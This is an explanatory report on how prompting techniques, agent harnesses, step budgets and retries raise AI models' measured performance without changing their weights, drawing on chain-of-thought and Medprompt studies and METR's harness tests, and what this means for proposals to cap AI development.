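# Capability gains from better use of fixed AI model weights after deployment

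## What can change while a model's weights stay fixed

The text that a large language model produces for a given input depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A developer can run a trained model for years without changing its weights. Its results often improve anyway, as users and developers word requests better, connect the model to tools, let it work longer, or run it several times and keep the best answer. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys such techniques along with cheap forms of further training. It estimates that most of them raised scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. The paper calls this measure compute-equivalent gain, and bases its estimates on other researchers' results rather than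 new experiments.

Such gains matter for proposals to halt AI development at a chosen level. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends, the US and Chinese governments delay the creation of superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast episode about the plan, describe a pause in the mid-2030s at AI that resembles top human experts but works faster and costs less. The pause would give researchers time for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Carlsmith gives the basic reason for this in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*: safety work takes time at each stage of development, even if AI systems do most of it. These arguments assume that a model's abilities stay the same while people study it, but a model halted at roughly human level could become more capable if people found better ways to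 use it.

### How a model carries out a request

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of data, most of it text. Post-training covers all later training of the weights, including training on instructions paired with good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, to include a model's use of more computing power to produce an answer. That extra computation doesn't change the weights. It is inference compute, the computation used to run a model rather than train it.

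Models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output. Such a function cannot open files or save notes for later, so it needs a surrounding program to do this, which engineers call a harness or sometimes a scaffold. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) uses an example from the AI company Anthropic's product documentation, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

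*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows one request through a harness called Qwen Code. A programmer reports that a software test fails. The harness sends the model a text containing standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the programmer's request. A tool is any outside function that the model can call by writing the right words, such as a command line, a file reader or an editor. The model writes a sentence or two of reasoning and then a call to the command line to run the failing test. Because the model produces only text, the harness has to recognise the call, run the command and add the output to the record of the conversation. It then sends the whole record, which now includes the error message, back to the model. The model calls a tool to read the relevant source files, then edits the code and runs the test again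 in the same way. This loop of reasoning, action and result repeats until the tests pass or the harness stops it.

The model keeps no memory between turns of this loop. Its earlier findings about the bug exist only in the record that the harness sends back, so if the harness drops the wrong paragraph, the model loses a finding it had already made. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that changes to this part of Qwen Code, its context management, were among those most often associated with worse results.

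### What people can vary around the weights

The prompt is the easiest thing to change, including its wording, its examples and the answer format it requests. The tools available to the model can also change. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can write a short program and have a computer run it, which removes the mistakes even though the model itself multiplies no better than before. A harness can also add memory by saving notes outside the context window and putting them back when they become relevant.

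The number of tokens or steps a model is allowed can matter as much as any of these. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on the web, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with limits of 100 and 200 steps. The share of tasks it completed perfectly rose from 44.5% at the lower limit to 76.5% at the higher one. Many of the failures at 100 steps were tasks the model had not finished. The higher limit did not fix every failure. Asked to plan a birthday weekend in New York, the model spent 140 steps comparing one hotel chain's rates, never opened the pages with the prices it was supposed to record, and used all 200 steps without writing the plan.

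A model's success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same tasks on simulated web services, five times each. All 19 scored between 85% and 92% when one success in five attempts was enough, but the range was 42% to 86% when all five had to succeed. A weak model with five tries therefore comes close to a strong one, provided someone can tell which try was right and the failed ones did no harm. Wan and colleagues point out that a system acting on live services can't assume retries are harmless, because each call may change something.

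A harness can also run several copies of one model, with one copy dividing up the work, others doing the parts and another checking the results. People can also replace the whole harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test of mobile software tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% in one coding harness and 12% in another. The test had only 50 tasks, so the model solved one task in the first harness and six in the second.

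Newer harnesses are not reliably better. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model on 50 programming tasks. They found no statistically significant rise in the share of tasks solved, though later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. A sample of 50 tasks would miss a small gain, but the result shows that we can't assume months of harness development will improve a fixed model's performance.

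### How small gains grow over long tasks

When a change does help, the apparent size of the improvement depends heavily on the length of the task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and each step succeeds or fails independently. A model with 95% reliability per step completes the task with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 99% reliability per step, the probability is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A gain of four percentage points on single steps therefore more than doubles the success rate on the whole task, and someone who measured only finished tasks might well conclude that they were testing a much more capable model.

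Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, put this in general form. If p is the reliability per step, the chance of getting through t steps is pᵗ, and the length of task at which success falls to a rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a success rate of one half, 95% reliability gives a length of about 14 steps and 99% gives about 69.

A harness alone could produce that jump. Suppose it checks every step and has the model redo any step that fails, and this fixes four out of five mistakes. The error rate per step would drop from 5% to 1%, and the model would complete 82% of tasks instead of 36% with the same weights.

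The arithmetic holds only if reliability is constant, steps are independent and every uncorrected error is fatal. Sinha and colleagues themselves showed that real models violate these conditions. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best of these fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, later accuracy fell further, which showed that mistakes in the context made new mistakes more likely. Models that reason at length before they answer did not show this effect.

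Multiplying success rates on single steps can overestimate or underestimate how often a model completes a whole chain. In *h1* (2025), a study of chained school mathematics problems, a model solved 82.8% of single problems, which predicts 56.8% for chains of three, but it solved only 20.1% of those chains. Wan and colleagues found the opposite with chains of 20 dependent subtasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 94.9% on the subtasks taken singly, which predicts about 35% for the chains, but it completed 72.7%. The chains came from only eleven simulated environments, so the uncertainty is wide (a 90% interval from 45.5% to 90.9%), but even the lower end is above the prediction. Part of the excess comes from the grading, which checked only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlation, since a model that handles the early part of an environment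 well tends to handle the later part well too. The 20-step calculation is a guide to how sensitive long tasks are to small changes, but it is a poor way to forecast a particular score.

### Three senses of capability

One could ask whether the model in the checking harness example became more capable or had been capable all along. "Capable" has at least three meanings, and arguments about capped models go wrong when they switch between them.

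Measured performance is the score that a particular set-up achieved on particular tasks. The set-up includes the model, harness, prompt and budget, and changing any of them can change the score.

A model's weights can contain ability that its answers do not show. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws on an old distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. A child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs may still fail a test of that understanding because the wording of the question confused her. A model that has had only pretraining may fail the same test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Elicitation means getting a model to show ability it already has. The elicitation gap is the difference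 between the ability measured by a test and the ability that would be measured with the best feasible elicitation.

Failed attempts, however many, cannot prove that a fixed model has no capability left to find. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Trying is a familiar idea for people, but for a language model testers have to substitute the best prompts, tools and budgets they can think of. Their results therefore give a lower bound on what the model can do, which a better harness may later raise.

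The remaining sense is ability that the weights do not yet support under any prompt or harness, but that further training would create. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small set of data or tasks. Unlike changes to prompts, tools and budgets, it alters the weights. It does not require the new pretraining that building a new model would, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that it typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training.

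Fine-tuning can bring out abilities a model already has as well as add new ones. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that it mostly brings out existing abilities, and compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which a team keeps its chassis and engine but gains a lot of speed from better aerodynamics. Its example is a small open model whose average test score rose from 35 to 48 through better post-training, with most of the pretraining unchanged. The article also acknowledges that post-training can teach new skills and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. Inexpensive training can raise the score either way, which matters more to the opening question than exactly where that line falls.

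### Three kinds of cap

A model is capped when its developers or regulators decide against training a more capable successor for a time. That decision does not determine what happens to the existing model.

The strictest version freezes the harness along with the weights. The developer offers the model only inside its own program, with set tools, a set budget and a set number of copies. Users can still improve their prompts and retry when they get a poor answer. More seriously, anyone whose own software can send requests to the model can build a loop like Qwen Code's around it, making the frozen harness part of a larger one that can still change. The cap therefore depends on controlling access, which is much harder than promising not to change the product.

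A looser cap would freeze the weights without restricting how they are used. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a similar proposal, in which the government could require AI companies, for a limited period, to spend all their computing power on serving existing models to outside customers, leaving none for training. It lists two main pitfalls: companies might stockpile data for later training, and "human-driven inference efficiency improvements would continue". Efficiency improvements leave the weights unchanged, but they let the same money pay for more steps and more attempts. In *Odysseys*, doubling the step limit raised one model's result by 32 percentage points. An alternative version of the proposal would let companies use AI in their research only if the model had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. That rule would restrict the age of the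 weights but not the age of the harness, so companies could use a nine-month-old model with a harness they had kept improving since.

Capability gains are least limited for an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. People can then freely change the harness and fine-tune the model, which can bring out hidden abilities and add new ones. Davidson and colleagues warned that such enhancements would be hard to govern because so many kinds of actors could develop them. When the weights are published, those actors include anyone who can pay for fine-tuning, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

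## Prompts that unlocked reasoning in models already released

In 2021, the usual way to give a language model a new task was few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few example questions with their answers, followed by a new question. This worked poorly on problems that take several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) changed only the example answers, adding the working before each result. They called this working a chain of thought, and large models imitated the format. They wrote eight such examples by hand and used them for almost all of their arithmetic tests.

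One of those tests was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that take several steps. PaLM, then Google's largest model, solved 17.9% of them with ordinary examples and 56.9% with worked ones. The best earlier result, 55%, came from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI researchers had fine-tuned on thousands of such problems and combined with a second model trained to check the answers.

### One problem worked both ways

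Wei and colleagues illustrate the method with a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt included an ordinary example, but when given a worked example it wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, then answered correctly.

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it answers at once, it has to do both the subtraction and the addition in a single round of computation. If it writes out the working, it gets another round for every token, and it can use partial results from the text instead of carrying them internally. Once it has written the 3, it only has to add 3 + 6.

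Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra computation alone explained the gain. They had LaMDA, an older Google model, write a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. It solved 6.4% of GSM8K this way, compared with 6.5% with ordinary examples and 14.3% with a chain of thought. It scored 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer, so the benefit did not come simply from the examples activating relevant knowledge. For this model at least, the content of the intermediate text mattered more than its length.

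The prompt helped only large models. When asked to write out its reasoning, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K, while one with 175 billion rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. The smaller models wrote fluent but illogical working. The gain also depended on the task. On problems with a single operation, the large GPT-3 model scored 90.9% without a chain of thought and 88.8% with one. The worked examples showed models a procedure, but the weights already had to contain the ability to carry out each step.

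Finding the right prompt could take some luck. Wei and colleagues wanted a chain-of-thought prompt that would get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them failed to write one, and then a third wrote a prompt that got the model to solve the task perfectly.

### One sentence instead of worked examples

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, May 2022) showed that the examples were not necessary. The researchers gave the model a question with no examples (zero-shot prompting) and began its answer with "Let's think step by step". The model then wrote its reasoning. A second prompt contained the question, that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", which made the model state a result that a program could score.

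"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" mainly tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised the model's score from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight worked examples, which someone had to write, still did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%.

Some of the other gains in the paper had little to do with reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, the model rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but guessing would give about 50%. When the researchers changed only the phrase that asked for the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without step-by-step reasoning and 52.3% with it. The original prompt had evidently kept the model from giving its answer in a usable form. A similar problem inflated the gain on a task about whether a coin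 is still heads up after several people may have flipped it. The new phrase raised the baseline on that task from 12.8% to 53.8%, and step-by-step reasoning raised the score further, to 87.8%. The GSM8K gain was almost the same under both phrases. The sentence therefore brought out real ability on multi-step problems, but on StrategyQA it only made up for a flaw in the original prompt.

### Taking a vote

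Even with a good prompt, a model gets some of its attempts wrong. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had the model solve each problem 40 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and took the most common final answer. This works because correct solutions reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. The method needs no further training or known correct answers, but a program must be able to compare the final answers, so essays would require some other way to decide which of them agree.

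Majority voting over several sampled answers raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Kojima and colleagues report similar gains without any examples in the prompt. With the same weights, PaLM solved 12.5% of the problems when it answered directly, 43.0% when it reasoned step by step, and 70.1% when it combined step-by-step reasoning with voting.

These are large gains, but many of the models were new when researchers tested them. The table gives four GSM8K results and the time between each model's appearance and the method's publication.

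| Method and publication date | Model | Model available | Gap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, January 2022 | LaMDA | Announced May 2021 | 8 months | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| Worked examples, January 2022 | text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | None | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| "Let's think step by step", May 2022 | text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | 2 months | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Voting over 40 attempts, March 2022 | code-davinci-001 | August 2021 at the earliest | Up to 7 months | 14.6% | 23.4% |

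PaLM is not in the table because Google announced it in April 2022, after the first version of the chain-of-thought paper. Text-davinci-002 is also newer than that version, and Wei and colleagues added its scores in a revision. Text-davinci-002 had further training that the GPT-3 model OpenAI first offered to developers in June 2020 lacked, so its scores are not evidence of what the 2020 model could have done, or that the 2020 model's reasoning ability went unnoticed for 19 months. The two models that had been out for more than half a year improved by about 8 and 9 percentage points, much less than the newer ones.

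### Medprompt

GPT-4 is a later example. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and that November *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee et al., 2023) described Medprompt, a combination of prompting techniques that Microsoft researchers had developed on medical exam questions.

In Medprompt's preparation stage, GPT-4 writes a chain of thought for each question in a training set, and the program discards the questions GPT-4 gets wrong. When a new question arrives, the program finds the five most similar stored questions and adds them to the prompt with their reasoning. GPT-4 then answers the new question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time because models tend to favour certain positions. The program takes the most common answer.

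The main test was MedQA, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 had scored 81.4% with five fixed examples in its prompt, below the 86.5% of Google's Med-PaLM 2. With Medprompt it scored 90.2%, and it matched or beat Med-PaLM 2 on all nine medical datasets. The models tied on professional medicine, and GPT-4 led by only 0.2 points on questions about research abstracts. The result shows that a general model with good prompts could overtake a model fine-tuned for medicine that had been ahead of it. It doesn't show that prompting is better than fine-tuning, because the two systems started from different general models.

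Nori and colleagues added the techniques one at a time to estimate how much each contributed on MedQA. Chain of thought added 3.4 percentage points, and few-shot examples and shuffled voting added 2.2 each. The researchers treat these figures as approximate because they depend on the order in which the techniques are added. GPT-4 scored 86.9% with its own explanations in the prompt, compared with 83.8% with explanations that clinicians had written for the Med-PaLM work.

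Trying many prompts on one test may produce a prompt that works only on that test. To check for this, the researchers set aside a fifth of each dataset until the end. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the ones they had worked with. It also beat plain zero-shot prompting by 7.3 points on exams in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing, compared with 7.1 points on the medical tests. The method was therefore not specific to medicine, though all of these exams were multiple choice.

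A year later, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reported that the 81.4% for plain GPT-4 came from the original model, while Medprompt had run on GPT-4 Turbo, a version from November 2023. Some of the difference may therefore come from new weights. The paper's results for a later model, GPT-4o, better show the gain from prompting. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on MedQA with no examples, about 88% with a few examples and about 92% with Medprompt. The last step raised the cost of the whole test from roughly $5 to $50.

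### When the same prompts stopped helping

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. With no examples or special instructions, o1-preview scored 96.0% on the MedQA questions, well above GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. Nori and colleagues then tested the parts of Medprompt on o1-preview separately.

Five examples in the prompt made o1-preview significantly worse on MedQA, and examples slightly lowered its scores on average across all the benchmarks. A more detailed description of the task helped a little. Voting over several shuffled attempts still improved the score on every benchmark, and telling the model to reason for longer increased both the number of tokens it used and its accuracy. The parts of Medprompt that added computation therefore still helped, but the part that showed the model how to reason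 no longer did. MedQA scores had little room left to improve by then, and some of its questions have wrong or ambiguous answers, so 96% may be close to the highest score that any model could get.

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the second of the Prompting Science Reports from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested eight models on 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each question 25 times under every prompt. Among models without built-in reasoning, "think step by step" raised the average score of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 13.5% and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11.7%, compared with an instruction to answer directly. That comparison overstates the prompt's benefit, because many of the models reasoned anyway without either instruction. Among reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9% and o4-mini 3.1%, while Gemini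 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%. The instruction also made the reasoning models take 20% to 80% longer to answer.

An average score can hide a loss of reliability. Meincke and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by 17.2% when they counted only questions the model got right in all 25 attempts. With the prompting, the model made occasional mistakes on questions it otherwise answered correctly every time.

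Meincke told Penn Today, in connection with the fourth report, that another commonly recommended technique, assigning a model an expert role, matters less now than people once assumed. However, Wharton GAIL's *Research and Insights* describes another report in the series in which small changes to the prompt or the scoring method produced dramatically different results from the same model. People can still gain or lose a lot on a particular question, but phrases that help on questions in general have become hard to find.

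Two papers suggest that elaborate prompting techniques add little to a plain request for reasoning. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that five techniques of very different complexity each improved on direct prompting by 3.9 to 4.7 percentage points, with no clear difference among them. All five led the model to reason before it answered. Two techniques that did not ask for reasoning brought no improvement, including one that made the prompt much longer by repeating it. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found no technique that was best in every domain, and the differences it measured were not statistically significant.

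### Absorption into the next model

The most likely reason for the decline is that developers train the useful behaviour into later models. Nori and colleagues describe an early method from 2022, the Self-Taught Reasoner. A model writes several solutions to each problem, the developer fine-tunes it on those that reach the right answer, and the cycle repeats. Medprompt filtered GPT-4's explanations in much the same way, but put the ones it kept in the prompt instead of training on them. After enough training on its own correct solutions, a model writes out its reasoning without being asked, so asking for it adds little. OpenAI advises against chain-of-thought prompts for o1.

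If this explanation is right, a prompt should help older models more than their successors. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) tested this in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, using five techniques on 218 programming tasks with an older and a newer model from each of three families. Structured prompts did less for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and sometimes made GPT-4o's results worse. The newer Qwen model, however, still benefited substantially from examples. Results for the two Mistral models were mixed and are hard to interpret, because one has 7 billion weights and the other 123 billion. Whether a newer model has absorbed a technique seems to depend on what its developer chose to train it to do.

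Nori and colleagues' results on the February 2024 Japanese medical licensing exam are also consistent with absorption. GPT-4 Turbo scored 92.7% with Medprompt, and GPT-4o got the same score with no examples. But GPT-4o differed from its predecessor in many other ways, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to training on reasoning.

Fixed weights cannot incorporate a new prompting technique, so GPT-4 Turbo still needs Medprompt as much as it did in 2023, although a developer could build the same steps into the harness so that users never have to know about them. The size of the gain from prompting therefore depends on when a cap takes effect. A large model frozen in early 2022 would have become much better at multi-step problems once people learned to ask it to write out its working. The same request would add only a few points, if any, to a model frozen after training like o1's, because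 that model already writes out its working.

Testing a model with known prompting methods doesn't show what undiscovered methods could achieve. Before the chain-of-thought paper, a tester could easily have concluded that prompting had reached its limit on GSM8K. In Kojima and colleagues' experiments, text-davinci-002 scored 15.6% with either two or eight ordinary examples, but 48.7% with eight examples that included the reasoning.

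## METR's tests of GPT-4 and later models in different harnesses

The Medprompt results mixed the effects of new prompts and a newer model. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, separated these effects in a March 2024 study of GPT-4 as an agent, a model that acts over many steps through a harness. The researchers wanted to know how much of an agent's success came from OpenAI's post-training and how much outsiders could add afterwards, partly to help testers decide how large a safety margin to add to their results. They left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably came from a different pretrained model.

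### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The researchers assembled 195 tasks in 12 families. Some tasks required the agent to repair a faulty server, build a small website or fine-tune an image classifier. Others required it to answer difficult science questions with web access or estimate unknown quantities without it. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the final score. METR had not used these tasks while developing the harnesses, and the researchers believed that the models had not seen them in pretraining. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Success rates had levelled off by the time agents reached this limit, so the failures were not due to a shortage of tokens.

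The team compared four versions of its own harness, which roughly retraced a year of development:

- The basic version had a short prompt and let the model run shell commands and Python code by writing them in a set text format.
- The chat version used OpenAI's message format and its built-in syntax for calling tools.
- The "all tools" version added web browsing, file editing, image input and tools for structured reasoning, along with better prompts.
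- The most elaborate version had the model propose eight possible actions at every step, and a reward model, which is a model trained to score outputs, chose among them.

The researchers made the reward model by fine-tuning a copy of the same GPT model on 8,947 human ratings of actions. The weights that proposed actions stayed fixed, but the harness now included a second set of weights that had been trained further. This harness also used about twice as many tokens for the same number of steps.

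In the basic harness, GPT-4 without post-training solved 5% of the tasks (±2 percentage points), even with a demonstration in its prompt. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% (±6) in the same harness and 38% (±6) in the most elaborate one. OpenAI's post-training thus added 25 points, about three times the 8 points added by METR's more elaborate harness. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate harness produced about as large a gain as the post-training did.

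The 8-point gain from the harness was not statistically significant, so the harness may have added nothing, but this does not show that the gain was small. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical, a range around 8 points that includes zero also includes 16.

METR also ran the same model in two popular open-source agents: AutoGPT, and LangChain's version of the simple ReAct design. Both did noticeably worse than the basic harness. The ReAct agent performed very poorly until METR added its own code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran too long. A developer using AutoGPT could therefore have clearly improved performance by switching to the basic harness.

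### Reasons the estimates could be wrong

Some features of the study probably exaggerated the gains. The researchers chose tasks that they expected to be suitably difficult for these agents, and they kept some task families only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in them. A broader mix, with more tasks that every agent solves or every agent fails, would have shown smaller differences. The researchers also spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model. More work on those prompts might have raised its 5% score and narrowed the gap that METR credited to post-training, though that work would itself have been elicitation.

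Other features of the study probably made the gain from outside effort look too small. The team could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which offered training on example answers and probably adjusted only a small part of the weights. It never used human demonstrations to train the model that proposed actions, although this was an obvious technique to try. OpenAI may have put less work into dangerous capabilities, which would leave more room for easy improvement, but the tasks had little to do with them. The researchers also developed their techniques mainly on GPT-4 before applying them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they may have overestimated the gap between the two models, which they used to judge the size of the other gains. METR concluded that dramatic improvements on a well-trained agent did not seem easy, but it still expected "substantial headroom to remain".

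Guidelines for testers that METR (2024) published in the same month suggest why post-training might use up the easy gains. They sort an agent's failures by how hard they are to fix. "Spurious" failures have a simple remedy that works on nearly all tasks. For example, a model may wait for approval from a user who isn't there, or a bug may cut off the end of its instructions. "Real" failures, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept, have no obvious remedy. "Tradeoffs" are problems whose remedy could do harm elsewhere. For example, an agent that runs out of tokens because it checks every step could check less, but it would then make more mistakes on other tasks.

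Under the guidelines, testers improve the agent on one set of tasks and then measure it on another. If a spurious failure appears in the final test, they fix it and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success. Real failures that remain after an honest effort count as failures. The score is meant to estimate what the model could do after moderate further work, without requiring the testers to do all of that work.

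In METR's account, a model fresh from pretraining fails mostly for spurious reasons, such as not following instructions. Post-training removes these failures, leaving harness developers with the harder, "real" ones. However, METR had not yet checked whether failures divide this way, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". Its "real" failures also include some that a better harness could fix, but only with a lot of labour. A capped model might receive that much labour over several years.

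### Time horizon

In 2025 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* replaced the simple share of tasks solved with a measure based on how long the tasks take people. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they need. It estimates the times for the rest. It then fits a curve to each agent's results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%. One can write the curve as

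p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where p is the chance of success, t the time that the task takes a person, h the 50% time horizon and b the steepness of the curve. The horizon measures difficulty. An agent with a horizon of two hours usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which implies a b of roughly 0.8. At that steepness, doubling the 50% horizon raises the chance of success on a task as long as the old horizon from 50% to about 64%. A rise of 8 percentage points from 50%, the size of the harness gain in the GPT-4 study, would lengthen the horizon by about half.

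Horizons are too imprecise to show a gain of that size reliably. METR estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the original results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the horizon for each. The range that contains 95% of the recalculated horizons has usually run from about half to about twice the main estimate, and has been wider for recent models. Comparisons are somewhat more precise when two agents attempt the same tasks, because a sample with many hard tasks lowers both agents' horizons.

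### Claude Code and Codex against METR's own harnesses

In February 2026 METR used this measure to test whether developers' own coding harnesses would get better results from their models than METR's harnesses did. Anthropic had optimised Claude Code for its Claude models, and OpenAI had optimised Codex for its GPT models. METR's two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, were general-purpose. ReAct runs the same basic loop as Qwen Code, while Triframe resembles the elaborate harness of 2024. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several copies propose actions and others rate the proposals.

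Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the bootstrap samples, so neither harness was consistently ahead. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5% of samples, which leans towards Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant. These percentages don't measure how large the differences were, so the 50.7% figure does not establish that Claude Code and ReAct are equally good.

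The comparison was demanding for Claude Code and Codex because METR compared each with the METR harness that suited its model. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 had done better in ReAct than in Triframe, and GPT-5 had done better in Triframe. METR normally chooses a harness for each new model on a small separate set of tasks before the main test, so its published time horizons already include some of the gain from picking a suitable harness.

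One possible explanation for the result was that Claude Code needed more tokens. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per task, and its results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the end of that budget. METR reran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. It did not repeat the GPT-5 test, which had a budget of 16 million.

The researcher also read transcripts and found mistakes that suggest a mismatch between harness and test. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended with a report that offered further help, though there was no user. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 worked through a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, it could query a function only a limited number of times. It used most of those queries in an automated script that did not print the results,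 so it got no information from them. A person watching could have corrected any of these errors, and people usually do watch when they use Claude Code or Codex.

The test also used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI had adapted for Codex. The researcher thought GPT-5-Codex might do better in Codex, but doubted that it would more than double the horizon. A harness that doubled a fixed model's horizon would still equal several months of progress in new models. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and about every four months from 2023.

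An earlier test makes such a large gain from Codex less likely. In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own harness. A simple harness with autocompaction, which shortens the record of earlier work when the context window fills up, also seemed to do worse than METR's standard one. These results were preliminary, and technical problems prevented METR from using exactly the same tasks for each harness.

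Even small differences between harnesses can affect the results. When METR moved its tests from its own software to a widely used framework called Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 scored significantly higher in METR's software, where o3's horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 in Inspect. METR took this as evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the harness and its prompts. On a newer set of tasks, though, o3's horizon was almost the same in both, at 116 and 119 minutes.

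METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) later described an error in the curve-fitting that had lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models. The error probably had little effect on the comparisons between harnesses, since it would have changed both of a model's horizons similarly.

### How far the result extends

These tests give some support to the view that a better harness adds little once a developer has post-trained a model well. They most strongly support a narrower claim, that two polished commercial harnesses did not clearly beat a competent general one on self-contained software tasks. The gain from switching harnesses depends heavily on which one the model starts in. If a regulator had measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only in Codex, the model's horizon on these tasks might later have almost tripled when someone moved it to METR's harness, with no change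 to the weights.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that harnesses matter much more than METR's results suggest. It attributes much of the improvement in AI coding between April and December 2025 to Claude Code and Codex rather than to better models. The post also claims that METR doesn't test these harnesses, but a commenter corrected this. Its evidence is what software engineers noticed in their work. But many of them placed the sudden improvement in November, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 alongside a major update to Claude Code, so their experience can't show which one caused it.

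The engineers could still be right about their own work, because it differs from the tests. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program can score the results. Most professional programming depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with an existing codebase. A harness that searches a large codebase well, or shows the programmer its plan before acting, could help a lot with that work but hardly at all in METR's tests. METR has not compared harnesses in tests where a person works alongside the model, so its results don't show how much Claude Code or Codex adds in ordinary use.

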